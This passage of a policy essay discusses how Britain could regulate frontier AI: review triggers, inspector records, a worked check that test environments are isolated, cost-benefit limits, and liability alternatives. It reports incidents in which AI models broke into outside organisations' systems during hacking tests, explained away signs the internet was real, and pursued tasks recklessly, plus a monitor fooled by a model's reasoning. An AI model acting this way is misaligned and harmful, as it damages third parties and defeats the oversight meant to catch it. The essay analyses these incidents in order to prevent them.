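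A new regulator might not be ready to decide all four kinds of case on time. It could begin by requiring developers to notify it before each of the first three steps, with a fixed period in which it could object. Developers would need its permission only before publication. The weakness is that an overworked regulator would let risky models through by missing its deadlines.

### What should trigger a fresh review

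Because a yearly review can come too late, the developer should have to review its safety case if any of these happens:

- **The model changes.** Further training takes its test results beyond the range that the safety case covered.
- **Access changes.** The developer gives the model new tools, lets it work unsupervised for longer or offers it to a new group of customers.
- **A safeguard fails.** Somebody finds a reliable way past the filter, or the developer discovers that it was switched off.
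- **An incident or near miss occurs**, at this developer or at another with a similar model.
- **Outside evidence changes.** For example, a comparable model passes a test that the safety case assumed was too hard.
- **Key staff leave**, and nobody else can run a safeguard properly.
- **Six months pass** without any other trigger.

Developers adjust their models so often that fully reviewing every change would overwhelm both them and the regulator. Nuclear operators sort modifications by safety significance, and ONR concentrates on the serious ones. AI developers could do the same, with inspectors sampling the changes they classed as minor. After a serious trigger, the developer should tell the regulator within a few days and either show that the safety case still holds or restrict the model until it does.

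Near misses need a reporting rule because outsiders rarely hear of them. In October 2026, the UK government promised to look at how to identify and report them (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

### What the AI Security Institute can do now

If a developer agrees, the AI Security Institute can test a model before release, tell the developer about the model's weaknesses and publish the results. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Institutes in several other countries use its free testing software, Inspect.

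The institute can't compel cooperation or delay a release. It also has no right to see launch plans or the list of rejected safeguards, so it could not judge whether a developer had met a British-style duty even if the law imposed one.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model. Access resumed after 17 days, but a developer could have released a model in that time without British testing.

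Voluntary access may also make an institute worry that publishing a damaging finding will cost it access to the company's next model. There is no sign that this has influenced the institute's published results, and its December report on OpenAI's models was unflattering. Still, an inspector with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about losing access.

### The 2025 proposal for a regulator

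Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman wrote their proposal at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They want an independent regulator with expert staff and powers of supervision and enforcement. It would impose three obligations on frontier developers but leave them to choose the means:

1. **Safety:** don't impose intolerable risks on society by developing or deploying a model.
2. **Cybersecurity:** take measures to prevent theft of the model.
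3. **Transparency:** give relevant information to regulators, users and the companies that build on the model.

They argue for regulating developers as well as users because only developers can change the training data or teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Medicines are regulated similarly, with duties on the manufacturer, the doctor and the patient. They also expect most of the economic gain from AI to come from using it, so rules on a few developers would slow growth less than it first appears.

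Like New York's deleted ban, the safety obligation limits total risk but requires no reduction below the limit. Adding "and reduce the remaining risk so far as is reasonably practicable" would fill that gap, though somebody would still have to set the limit.

Ritchie and colleagues lean towards keeping the AI Security Institute separate from the regulator and having it advise the regulator. Companies may share more with scientists who can't fine them, and the American government might resent foreign regulation of American models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also opposes making the AI Security Institute a regulator. The separation is sensible, but it works only if the regulator can order a test when cooperation fails. The Commons committee's proposals for statutory access and a power to stop a release would give the regulator that ability.

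### Whether a regulator could do the work

The regulator would need fewer staff than one might expect. Suppose ten developers each take five models a year through the first three hold points, so the regulator has 150 decisions to make. If each decision takes four specialists three weeks, the regulator needs 1,800 specialist-weeks a year, or about 41 people working 44 weeks each. At £300,000 per person, they would cost about £12 million a year, which the regulator could recover from the developers, as ONR recovers most of its costs from the nuclear industry. Inspections, incidents and appeals would add to the total.

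Finding those 41 people would be harder than paying them. The institute has recruited well despite paying less than industry, so it can be done. But a regulator would compete for the same people and need some with rarer combinations of skills, such as a biologist who can also judge a filter test.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute could help private testing firms meet a standard, and that the national accreditation body could certify them. Accredited firms could do much of the routine testing for a regulator. If developers chose and paid their own testers, however, a firm with a reputation for finding problems might lose business. The regulator should therefore assign the testing firm and bill the developer.

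In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and co-authors advise California on putting SB 53 into practice. They think the state's early decisions will shape AI regulation there for years. These decisions include which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports. They also say California will need a stronger system of outside evaluation and better information about serious incidents.

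Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) is more critical than the Carnegie report. It argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie report describes what "trust but verify" is meant to become, but its recommendations also imply that verification is still weak. Routine inspection under a provision like section 20 would address this weakness directly.

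The careers of the Carnegie report's contributors also show how small the pool of experts is. One author has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves don't suggest that anyone acted improperly. But a regulator will have to hire from the companies it inspects and will lose staff to them. It should therefore bar inspectors from assessing a recent employer and make them wait before joining a company they have assessed.

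Even an independent inspector depends on evidence that the developer produced. The inspector should therefore choose the sample from the raw records, repeat some tests without telling the developer which ones, and question the engineers directly. Section 20 lets an inspector require someone to answer, but a court can't use the answer against that person in a prosecution.

### Developers outside Britain

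British inspectors could visit Google DeepMind in London. They could not enter an office in San Francisco or Hangzhou, and a director who never comes to Britain has little to fear from section 37. How much a British duty could achieve depends on the developer's connection with the country:

| Connection with Britain | What a regulator could do |
|---|---|
| The company trains or tests models in Britain | Use all the powers of inspection and prosecution |
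| It runs models abroad and sells access in Britain | Make access to the market conditional on a safety case, and stop sales |
| It publishes weights from abroad | Restrict British companies that host or use the model |
| It has no business in Britain | Share evidence with other governments |

Stopping sales of an AI model in Britain protects the country less than it would for most products, because somebody abroad could still use the model to design a virus that reaches Britain. The power to block sales is therefore useful mainly as leverage over developers, but Ritchie and colleagues warn that the British market is small enough for companies to leave.

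Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made a similar argument in December 2026, when he told the BBC that a UK law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The risk is real, but its size depends on what the law requires. A developer that already prepares a file for the EU's AI Office and, from 2028, an audit for Illinois could submit the same documents in Britain. The main addition would be the record of rejected safeguards, which is a small burden in return for keeping British customers. Hold points would be a larger burden if they delayed a worldwide launch.

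The government has meanwhile sought some powers over foreign companies. On 19 October 2026 it tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, have their models tested and impose sanctions if they refused. A developer could fall within the Bill as a "critical supplier" if an energy company used its model.

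Smith opposes the clause, partly because Parliament had little time to examine it. She also argues that regulation already delays British access to AI models, and cites a finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US. The figure for the EU was 11%. But Britain had no frontier AI safety law when those delays happened, so such a law can't have caused them. The four-percentage-point gap between Britain and the EU is a better first estimate of how much AI-specific rules might add to the UK figure, although other differences could explain it.

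The critical supplier route would at least establish that a British regulator can demand evidence from an American developer. But it would be a poor substitute for a general duty, because it is meant to protect the security of essential services. A model that helped a novice make a pathogen without affecting anyone's network could fall outside it.

An international agreement would do more, and the Commons committee is collecting evidence on a global AI safety convention that Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. Until one exists, a regulator could require any developer selling in Britain to appoint a representative there and keep a complete set of records where inspectors can access them.

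### The records an inspector would need

| Audit question | Records to keep | How an inspector could check them |
|---|---|---|
| Which options did the developer consider? | Every serious safeguard that staff or outside testers proposed, with its expected effect, its cost and the reason for rejecting it | Compare the list with engineers' messages and with rivals' safeguards |
| By what standard did it judge them? | The risk limit, good practice, value per life and disproportion factor it used, with earlier versions | Confirm that it fixed them before it saw the results |
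| What evidence supports the judgment? | Raw logs of every test, including abandoned ones, the exact model version, each expert's estimate, and proof that live safeguards were running | Rerun a sample and send test requests to the live system |
| Who may overrule it? | Who decided, what advice they received, who disagreed and whether they gained from an early release | Interview the dissenters privately |

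A company could still rewrite a file after something went wrong. To make such changes detectable, it could send the regulator a cryptographic hash of each file on the day it was finished. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different code. The regulator could later check whether anyone had altered the file, without learning its contents from the hash. A hash can't reveal that somebody left a safeguard off the list, so the inspector also needs the engineers' messages.

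Nuclear operators normally have to keep their safety records for 30 years. An AI developer should keep its records for as long as anyone can use the model and for several years afterwards, which means indefinitely if the weights have been published.

Legal professional privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, could create another gap because section 20 doesn't let inspectors demand documents it covers. A developer might therefore ask its lawyers to commission the comparison of safeguards, then refuse to disclose it. The law should require developers to keep a factual register of options, separate from any legal advice, and make it an offence not to.

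## Two safeguard decisions worked through

An imaginary developer has to decide whether to have someone check that a test environment has no internet connection before a model practises hacking inside it. Later, the developer has to decide whether to delay the model's release by four weeks for more testing. An auditor would apply the tests to each decision in the regulators' order: the tolerability limit, then good practice, then cost. A dagger (†) marks each invented number when it first appears and again in the audit files. Results calculated from those numbers have no mark.

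### The connection that nobody checked

Developers measure how well a new model can hack by having it break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They normally switch off the filters that would stop a customer from doing this, to see what the model can do without them. The test environment's isolation is then the main protection for everyone outside it.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which ran the test environments, knew about the connection, and Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic managed to contact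 two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

On 9 September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that included a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Besides the open connection, Anthropic found fault with the models' behavior, because they had explained away evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. But it believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

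Meta and OpenAI had also relied on Irregular. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that their models had also compromised outside organisations during the company's tests. OpenAI confirmed that it had expected those tests to be isolated, and a Meta spokesman blamed a misconfiguration too, according to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. A careful check by any one of the three developers might have exposed the problem for all of them.

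The 1974 Act probably wouldn't cover these intrusions, because nobody was in danger of injury. A duty on catastrophic risk should still cover the check, since the next model to find an open connection may be able to do much more damage.

### Proving that the environment is sealed

Nobody has a useful estimate of the chance that a model loose on the internet during a test would kill people, so a numerical limit doesn't help. HSE's other ground for forbidding an activity, that nobody could be confident of controlling it, is easier to apply. People know how to disconnect a computer, so the evaluation can go ahead if the developer disconnects it properly.

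Electricians face a very similar problem, because a circuit labelled as off may still be live. HSE's *Electricity at work* (2013) sets out established good practice for making sure it is off, and the main steps adapt easily to a test environment.

| Step | Electrical work | Cybersecurity evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect | Cut off every source of supply | Block every outside connection except the one to the model |
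| Lock | Each worker padlocks the switch and keeps the key | Require both companies' approval to reopen a connection |
| Prove | Test the circuit, whatever the label says | Try to reach outside addresses from inside the environment |
| Test the tester | Try the voltage detector before and after use | Make the same attempt from a connected machine, before and after |
| Get a second opinion | Have someone else check the precautions if the person doing the work also issues the permit | Have someone who didn't build the environment repeat the test and sign the record |

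Testing the tester is easy to forget. A broken testing tool that can't reach anything gives the same result as a sealed environment.

HSE also wants clear roles where two organisations share responsibility, for example when an electricity network and its customer both sign the permit. If Anthropic and Irregular had both needed to sign a statement about internet access, they would probably have discovered their misunderstanding before the first run.

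AISI published *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* in August 2025, five months before the earliest of the Claude incidents. It described isolating untrusted programs as common practice in software development and offered guidance on doing this for AI agents, including how to control network access.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, describes what the company now asks of outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the environment should have no internet access, and someone should verify this before every evaluation. The instructions should tell the model what is off limits, and a live monitor should end any run that breaks those limits. An auditor couldn't fairly judge a company's actions in January by a list published in August. But both companies had already intended the environment to be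 closed, and a developer that has decided to isolate a model can hardly argue that checking the isolation would be disproportionate.

No British regulator has recognised this check as good practice for AI. An auditor would be borrowing it from electrical work and software, much as ONR lets its inspectors borrow from outside the nuclear industry. This is easy to defend because the hazards are so similar. In both cases, people rely on a disconnection they haven't tested.

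A developer might object that time is short and the problem is rare. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its evaluations typically take 48 to 72 hours, and the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. But a developer can automate most of the check, and may need thousands of simulations before each release, so even a rare problem could occur. Irregular also accepts that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind.

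The auditor therefore doesn't need a value per life, a disproportion factor or even the engineer's hourly rate. The evaluation shouldn't start without a signed record of the check.

The check would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face, because they escaped through a software flaw that nobody knew about. It would not have helped the AI Security Institute (AISI) either, which had deliberately given models internet access so they had the same resources as a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

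The institute also says open access had been common practice in such evaluations, which shows why a regulator should judge a practice before recognising it. It will now require a positive reason for each connection. An evaluator with such a reason can't rely on the isolation check and has to show that its other controls are good enough.

### Four weeks and £100 million

The developer has now finished its planned tests, and its safety staff ask for four more weeks before release. They are worried about an attack that would kill 10,000† people. The delay would cost £100 million† in lost profit.

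There is no recognised period for testing a model, so good practice doesn't settle this decision. Irregular's evaluations take two or three days, while METR's initial agreement to investigate the Claude incidents runs for eight weeks. These are different jobs, and the developer can't infer from either how long is enough.

For the cost test, 10,000 deaths at the pipeline industry's £2.5 million per life come to £25 billion. Suppose the model will be on sale for one year†, and two experts agree that delaying release for extra testing would halve the chance of the attack in that year. The optimist puts the chance without the extra testing at 1 in 10,000†, so the delay would reduce it by 0.00005. The pessimist puts it at 1 in 100†, which makes the reduction 0.005.

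| Expert | Reduction in probability | Value of the reduction | With a factor of 10 | Must the developer wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.00005 | £1.25 million | £12.5 million | No |
| Pessimist | 0.005 | £125 million | £1.25 billion | Yes |

With a factor of 10, the break-even reduction is:

£100 million ÷ (£25 billion × 10) = 0.0004

The developer must therefore wait if the delay cuts the chance of the attack by at least 1 in 2,500. With a factor of 1, the break-even reduction is 1 in 250.

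The experts' estimates fall on opposite sides of the break-even point, but the rule for combining them affects the decision only for factors between about 1.6 and 8. With a factor of 10, the ordinary average of the two reductions (about 0.0025) and the geometric mean (0.0005) are both above the break-even point of 0.0004. With a factor of 1, the break-even point is 0.004, both averages are below it, and the developer may release. The decision depends mostly on whether the law requires gross disproportion, a point that Baker v Quantum left in doubt and the taskforce wants to change.

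The launch plan could matter just as much. If the delay also pushes back the model's successor, the developer only defers the year's profit of £1.3 billion (£25 million a week), which costs about £3.5 million. The break-even reduction falls to 0.000014, and the duty would require the delay even on the optimist's estimate.

### What the extra testing would find

Both experts assumed that four more weeks of testing would halve the risk. An auditor should question this, because testing reduces risk only if it finds a problem and the developer then fixes it or holds the model back. If the delay had only a 5%† chance of preventing the attack instead of 50%, both averages would fall below 0.0004 and the developer could release without waiting, even though neither expert's view of how dangerous the model was would have changed.

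Anthropic's assessment suggests that more of the same testing can achieve very little. Its pre-release audits gave no warning of behaviour this serious. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope, so another month of the same audits would probably have missed the problem too.

Tests aimed at the gap were much more informative. When Anthropic recreated the situation in simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, though the models may behave differently in a real setting. Anthropic also found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the worst incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it saw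 the reasoning and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. A developer could plausibly find and fix a fault like that in four weeks.

The auditor should therefore ask what the extra weeks would test that the developer hasn't already tested, and which results would stop the release. A pause with a definite purpose can be productive. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for roughly a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. The freeze shows that a frontier developer can stop some of its work for a month, but it doesn't show what a delayed launch would cost.

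The starting risk also has to be a number. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Halving that risk would justify the £100 million delay if those words mean 1 in 1,000†, but not if they mean 1 in 100,000†.

### Why the limit comes first

The developer started with the cost test and skipped the step before it, which is to check whether the risk is tolerable at all. If HSE's limit on societal risk is extended in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, an event that kills 10,000 people may have a probability of at most 1 in a million a year. Even the optimist's estimate of 1 in 10,000 is 100 times that limit.

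If the developer followed the optimist and looked only at cost, it would release the model immediately. Even if the delay removed all of the optimist's risk, the benefit would be only £25 million with a factor of 10 applied, a quarter of the cost. But the limit doesn't allow the developer to release the model at that level of risk. Waiting four weeks would halve the risk, but still leave it at 50 times the limit. The developer would need a much stronger measure, such as removing the dangerous capability or giving the model only to a few vetted customers.

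The cost test can never require this delay of a developer that keeps risk within the limit. A safeguard can't remove more risk than exists, so a reduction of 0.0004 is possible only if the attack was at least that likely to begin with. That probability is 400 times the extended limit and twice HSE's published limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more, so the argument holds even without extending the limit.

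For a risk that is just within the extended limit, the most that the cost test could require is:

1/1,000,000 × £25 billion × 10 = £250,000 a year

The justified spending is the same whether an event kills 1,000 people or a million, because the permitted frequency falls as fast as the number of deaths rises. A safeguard that protects against several dangers could justify more spending, but £100 million is 400 times this amount.

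So the value of the four weeks depends mainly on whether they would show if the model's risk is over the limit. No test can demonstrate a probability of 1 in a million, but four weeks might be enough to find a workable route to the attack, and the developer would then have to block it or withhold the model. The cost of the delay does not justify releasing a model whose risk might be far over the limit.

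A government might consider 1 in a million too strict for AI and choose another figure, but a developer that goes straight to the cost test has in effect chosen its own figure.

### The audit files

The files below use the four audit questions, and each entry is labeled as a checkable fact, a contestable estimate or a value judgment. An auditor can confirm a checkable fact from records or by repeating a test or calculation. A contestable estimate could turn out right or wrong, but nobody can yet be sure which. Evidence alone can't settle a value judgment.

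**File 1: the isolation check**

| Question | Entry | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The developer considered isolation with a check, isolation without one, and internet access with live monitoring | Checkable fact |
| Options | No other serious option was missing | Contestable estimate |
| Standard | The developer's written rule requires no internet access and a check before every evaluation | Checkable fact |
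| Standard | The rule is strict enough to count as good practice | Value judgment |
| Evidence | All 40† attempts to reach outside addresses failed, and the same tool worked on a connected machine before and after | Checkable fact |
| Evidence | Nobody changed the configuration between the check and the evaluation | Checkable fact |
| Evidence | The attempts covered every possible route out | Contestable estimate |
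| Evidence | The model can't escape through an unknown software flaw | Contestable estimate |
| Who may overrule | The checker did not build the environment and had the power to stop the evaluation | Checkable fact |
| Who may overrule | The developer and the evaluator both signed the record two hours† before the first run | Checkable fact |

**File 2: the four-week delay**

| Question | Entry | Type |
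|---|---|---|
| Options | The developer considered release now, a four-week delay, release to vetted customers only, and no release | Checkable fact |
| Standard | An event that kills 10,000† people may have a probability of at most 1 in a million a year | Value judgment |
| Standard | Preventing one death is worth £2.5 million, wherever the person lives | Value judgment |
| Standard | The disproportion factor is 10 | Value judgment |
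| Standard | The developer uses the ordinary average of the experts' estimates | Value judgment |
| Standard | The developer fixed all four of these rules before it saw the estimates | Checkable fact |
| Evidence | The attack would kill 10,000† people | Contestable estimate |
| Evidence | The chance of the attack during one year† on sale is between 1 in 10,000† and 1 in 100† | Contestable estimate |
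| Evidence | Four weeks of testing would halve that chance | Contestable estimate |
| Evidence | The launch plan keeps the successor's date unchanged if this model is late | Checkable fact |
| Evidence | The delay would lose £100 million† of profit | Contestable estimate |
| Evidence | On these figures, the break-even reduction is 0.0004 | Checkable fact |
| Evidence | The test plan lists six† scenarios that earlier tests did not cover | Checkable fact |
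| Who may overrule | The executive who decides has no bonus tied to the launch date | Checkable fact |
| Who may overrule | The optimist's written objection is in the file | Checkable fact |
| Who may overrule | There is no exceptional reason to allow a risk above the limit | Value judgment |

The evaluation can go ahead based on the entries in File 1, but the two doubts about the environment's containment are reasons to keep a live monitor running as well. An auditor could check most of the file in an afternoon.

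Given the entries in File 2, the developer can't release the model to the public now, and four more weeks of testing wouldn't change that unless the results showed the risk to be far lower than either expert thinks. A second auditor could dispute every estimate in the file and still reach the same conclusion, as long as they accepted the limit and put the chance of the attack above 1 in a million. If the regulator had fixed the limit in advance, the disagreement between the optimist and the pessimist wouldn't affect the decision.

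## How the duty compares with strict liability, fixed limits and detailed rules

The large fall in workplace deaths in Britain since 1974 doesn't by itself show that the reasonably practicable duty works, or that it would suit frontier AI. Governments could instead make developers pay for the harm they cause, set fixed limits, write detailed rules or ban some systems.

### Deaths at work since 1974

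Reported accidents at work killed 651 people in 1974, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1979). HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) gives a figure of 126 for the year to March 2026, or 0.37 per 100,000 workers. The real fall is larger, because the older count left out some kinds of work that the 1974 Act newly covered. Including them raised the 1978 total from 498 to 621. Neither count includes occupational disease, and HSE estimates that lung disease and cancer from past exposure at work still kill about 13,000 people a year.

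Britain also lost many of its most dangerous jobs. In the late 1960s, about 150 workers a year died in mining and quarrying, roughly as many as died each year in all industries in the late 2010s. Alan Spence (2022), a former chief statistician at HSE, makes this comparison in a companion paper to Ashton's essay on the Robens report.

*Trends and context to rates of workplace injury* (Davies and Jones, 2005) found that the rates of major injuries and of injuries causing more than three days' absence fell by about a third between 1986 and 2003. The shift towards safer occupations alone would have cut these rates by about 20%, or about 60% of the fall. The remaining 40% includes any effect of the duty, along with the effects of better machines and everything else that changed. The study doesn't cover deaths.

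Britain's rate of fatal injuries fell by 4.8% a year between 1974 and 2019/20, slightly faster than in the 1960s. But France's rate fell by 4.4% a year over much of the same period, and the rate in Poland, which was under communist rule until 1989, fell by 4.7%. Britain did better on non-fatal injuries, which fell by 4.0% a year since 1986, compared with 2.4% in France and 2.0% in Spain from slightly different starting dates. Spence concludes that the post-1974 system deserves part of the credit, especially for non-fatal injuries. That seems fair, though he assumed, without examining their laws, that the other countries had no similar system. The Act also created a new regulator, so the figures can't separate the effect of the duty's wording from that of the inspectors who enforced it.

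The record is least informative about the risks that matter most for AI. In the year to March 2026, 104 members of the public died in work-related accidents, about as many as before the pandemic. Spence did not cover major hazards. He points out that disasters are too rare for a count to be useful, so a study would have to look at warning signs such as gas leaks on oil platforms. For AI, the equivalent would be incidents such as a model reaching the open internet during a test.

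### What the duty has cost

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which wants to replace the gross disproportion test, collected examples of excessive caution. In one, a reactor's designers put the spent fuel pool in the usual place for that type of reactor. Some inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre lifting limit at Sizewell B, which has a different design. One suggested alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. The regulator accepted the original design after significant delay and expense. The same designers added costly air filters that reduced emissions by only one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

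The duty doesn't require spending of this kind, and operators can avoid it by arguing that less is enough. The Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months by making the case for less elaborate earthquake protection at a new facility. The taskforce says operators rarely do this, because they fear for their reputation with the regulator and have little financial reason to cut costs. One operator rejected a faster way of building because it thought the regulator would dislike it, although the regulator said nobody had asked.

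AI developers would probably behave differently. They compete for customers, and a short delay can cost them a lot of money, so they would have strong reasons to challenge an inspector. A new AI regulator should worry more about developers doing too little.

The taskforce's best-known example is the £700 million of fish protection at Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in Somerset. The total includes £500 million for slow-flowing water intakes, £150 million for a system that returns fish to the water and £50 million for a device that scares them away with sound. The taskforce cites modelling by the developer, EDF, which found that "these measures" would save 0.083 salmon a year, 528 twaite shad and small numbers of three other species.

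Critics dispute almost every part of this account. MacAulay (2025), in *Attacking nature protections with fudged figures is not the solution*, points out that the sound device costs £50 million, not the £700 million newspapers had reported. Natural England's *Hinkley Point C supporting sustainable growth and restoring the Severn Estuary* (2026) reports EDF's estimate that, without protection, the intakes would draw in over 7 million fish a year. About 2.6 million would probably still die with the new intakes and the return system, so those two measures may save millions of fish. Devon and Severn IFCA (2025), the local fisheries regulator, blames EDF's decisions for a seven-year delay to the sound device, which the planning consent has required since 2013.

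The fish protection measures come from planning and habitats law, so the example isn't evidence about the reasonably practicable duty, whoever is right about the fish. That law requires regulators to be certain that a project will not damage a protected site, which leaves little room to ask whether a safeguard is worth its cost. If the £700 million was excessive, that is an argument for a cost test like the one in the reasonably practicable duty.

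Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, of the University of Sussex, object more broadly in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given, never compared it with the alternatives and offered no readily checkable evidence for its claims about ALARP. The taskforce says it left out references to the evidence behind its case studies partly so that people would speak openly. That is understandable, but outsiders can't tell whether the examples are typical. The examples show that the duty can lead to waste, but they don't show how much it usually costs.

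### Six ways to control the same risk

The alternatives differ mainly in how they treat uncertainty. The table shows which party bears it, meaning which party loses out when nobody can tell how dangerous a model is.

| Approach | What somebody must prove | When it takes effect | Who bears the uncertainty | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonably practicable duty | The company exposed people to a risk. The company must then prove that it could not reasonably have done more | Before harm | Mostly the company | Leave safeguards off the list, or inflate their costs |
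| Negligence | The company's lack of reasonable care caused the injury | After harm | Mostly the victim | Avoid investigating or recording risks |
| Strict liability | The model caused the harm | After harm | The company, up to the value of its assets | Keep few assets in the business that takes the risk |
| Fixed limit | The risk is above the limit, or below it if the company has to prove its case | Before harm | Whoever has the burden of proof | Choose assumptions that give a low estimate |
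| Detailed rules | The company broke a rule | Before harm | The public, if the rules miss a danger | Follow the letter of the rule, or train the model to pass the test |
| Prohibition | The company developed a banned system, or recklessly risked doing so | Before harm | Depends on what the law presumes | Stay just outside the definition, or move abroad |

### Suing a developer for negligence

Suppose the developer releases its model without the three extra months of filter testing, and somebody uses the model to make a pathogen that kills 200 people. The victims' families could already sue for negligence, but they would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the deaths.

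In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) expect causation to be difficult to prove, since victims may never learn that an attacker used AI. They also expect courts to disagree about whether a developer is liable for a criminal's misuse of its model, much as American states disagree about whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings.

Negligence law has advantages over regulation. It covers new dangers before anyone writes a rule about them, and the court can examine what went wrong in the particular case. An industry also finds it harder to influence many separate courts than one regulator. Courts can also demand more than an industry normally does. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly had none, but the court still found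 a breach because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo.

The tugboat comparison is close to the British test but has no margin in favour of safety. If a safeguard costs £40 million and prevents £10 million of expected harm, a simple balance of the two would let the developer leave it out. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to £100 million, so it would have to adopt the safeguard. (After Baker v Quantum, a British court might not insist on that margin.)

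The effect on a company's records is probably more important. A developer that fears negligence claims may avoid looking for risks, because a document showing that it knew about a danger would help the families suing it. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, or treat doing so as evidence of care. The British duty's reverse burden of proof also encourages companies to keep records, because they can't easily meet that burden without them.

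Negligence cases can also take years, and most viable claims settle before judgment, so other developers may learn nothing about what reasonable care requires.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states published in July 2026, would apply this rule to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The harm has to reach one of four thresholds:

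- 100 deaths, in one event or over 12 months from one developer's models
- 500 serious injuries or illnesses, counted in the same way
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage over 12 months.

The families of the 200 victims would have to prove that the model caused the deaths, but not that three more months of testing would have been reasonable. The developer couldn't defend itself by saying that the model had acted unexpectedly. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, the families could recover full damages from any one of them. Developers also couldn't use contracts to pass the cost to their customers.

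The best argument for strict liability is that nobody outside the company has to know how safe the model is or which safeguards are practicable. The developer knows most about both, and it would pay for the harm if it misjudged them. It would therefore have a reason to adopt a safeguard that no inspector had thought of, and to hold back a model that remained dangerous after every precaution. Under negligence law, by contrast, a company that takes reasonable care does not have to compensate victims for the harm that still occurs.

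The thresholds in the bill weaken this incentive. If a model killed 60 people and met none of the other thresholds, their families would still have to sue for negligence. A family would also have to show that the total reached 100, though it might know only about its own loss. The bill's rule for published weights covers reasonably foreseeable harm within five years of release, but copies of the weights may last much longer.

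Strict liability could also discourage useful work, because a developer would pay for the harm its model does but wouldn't receive all the benefits. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this danger is greater under strict liability than under negligence. The British duty has a similar imbalance, because a developer can't count benefits to the public as a reason to refuse a safeguard.

### When the harm is larger than the company

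The usual objection to relying on liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose an accident would kill a million people. At £2.5 million per life, the harm would be £2.5 trillion. A £500 million safeguard that reduced the chance of the accident by 1 in 1,000 would prevent £2.5 billion of expected harm.

A company worth £100 billion could lose at most £100 billion in court, so the safeguard would save it an expected £100 million, which is less than it costs. A company worth £1 trillion would save an expected £1 billion and would adopt the safeguard. Liability can therefore influence the richest developers even for very large accidents. At the same value per life, £1 trillion covers 400,000 deaths, while a start-up worth £1 billion could pay for only 400. So the incentive is weakest for small companies, and a large one might try to put its riskiest model in a small subsidiary.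 The model bill partly prevents this by also applying to parent companies that manage the work, but it exempts passive investors.

No company could pay for human extinction, and there would be nobody left to sue it.

Compulsory insurance would help with accidents between these extremes, because the premium would make a company pay for part of the risk every year. But insurers usually cap what they will pay, and they may be unable to price a disaster that has never happened. The United States caps liability for nuclear accidents at the insurance available to the industry, which speeds up compensation, but an accident could still do more damage than the cap covers. The model bill doesn't require insurance. A legislature could also let courts award damages above the actual harm after a smaller accident, to reflect the larger one that nearly happened, but this would work only if the law covered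 smaller accidents.

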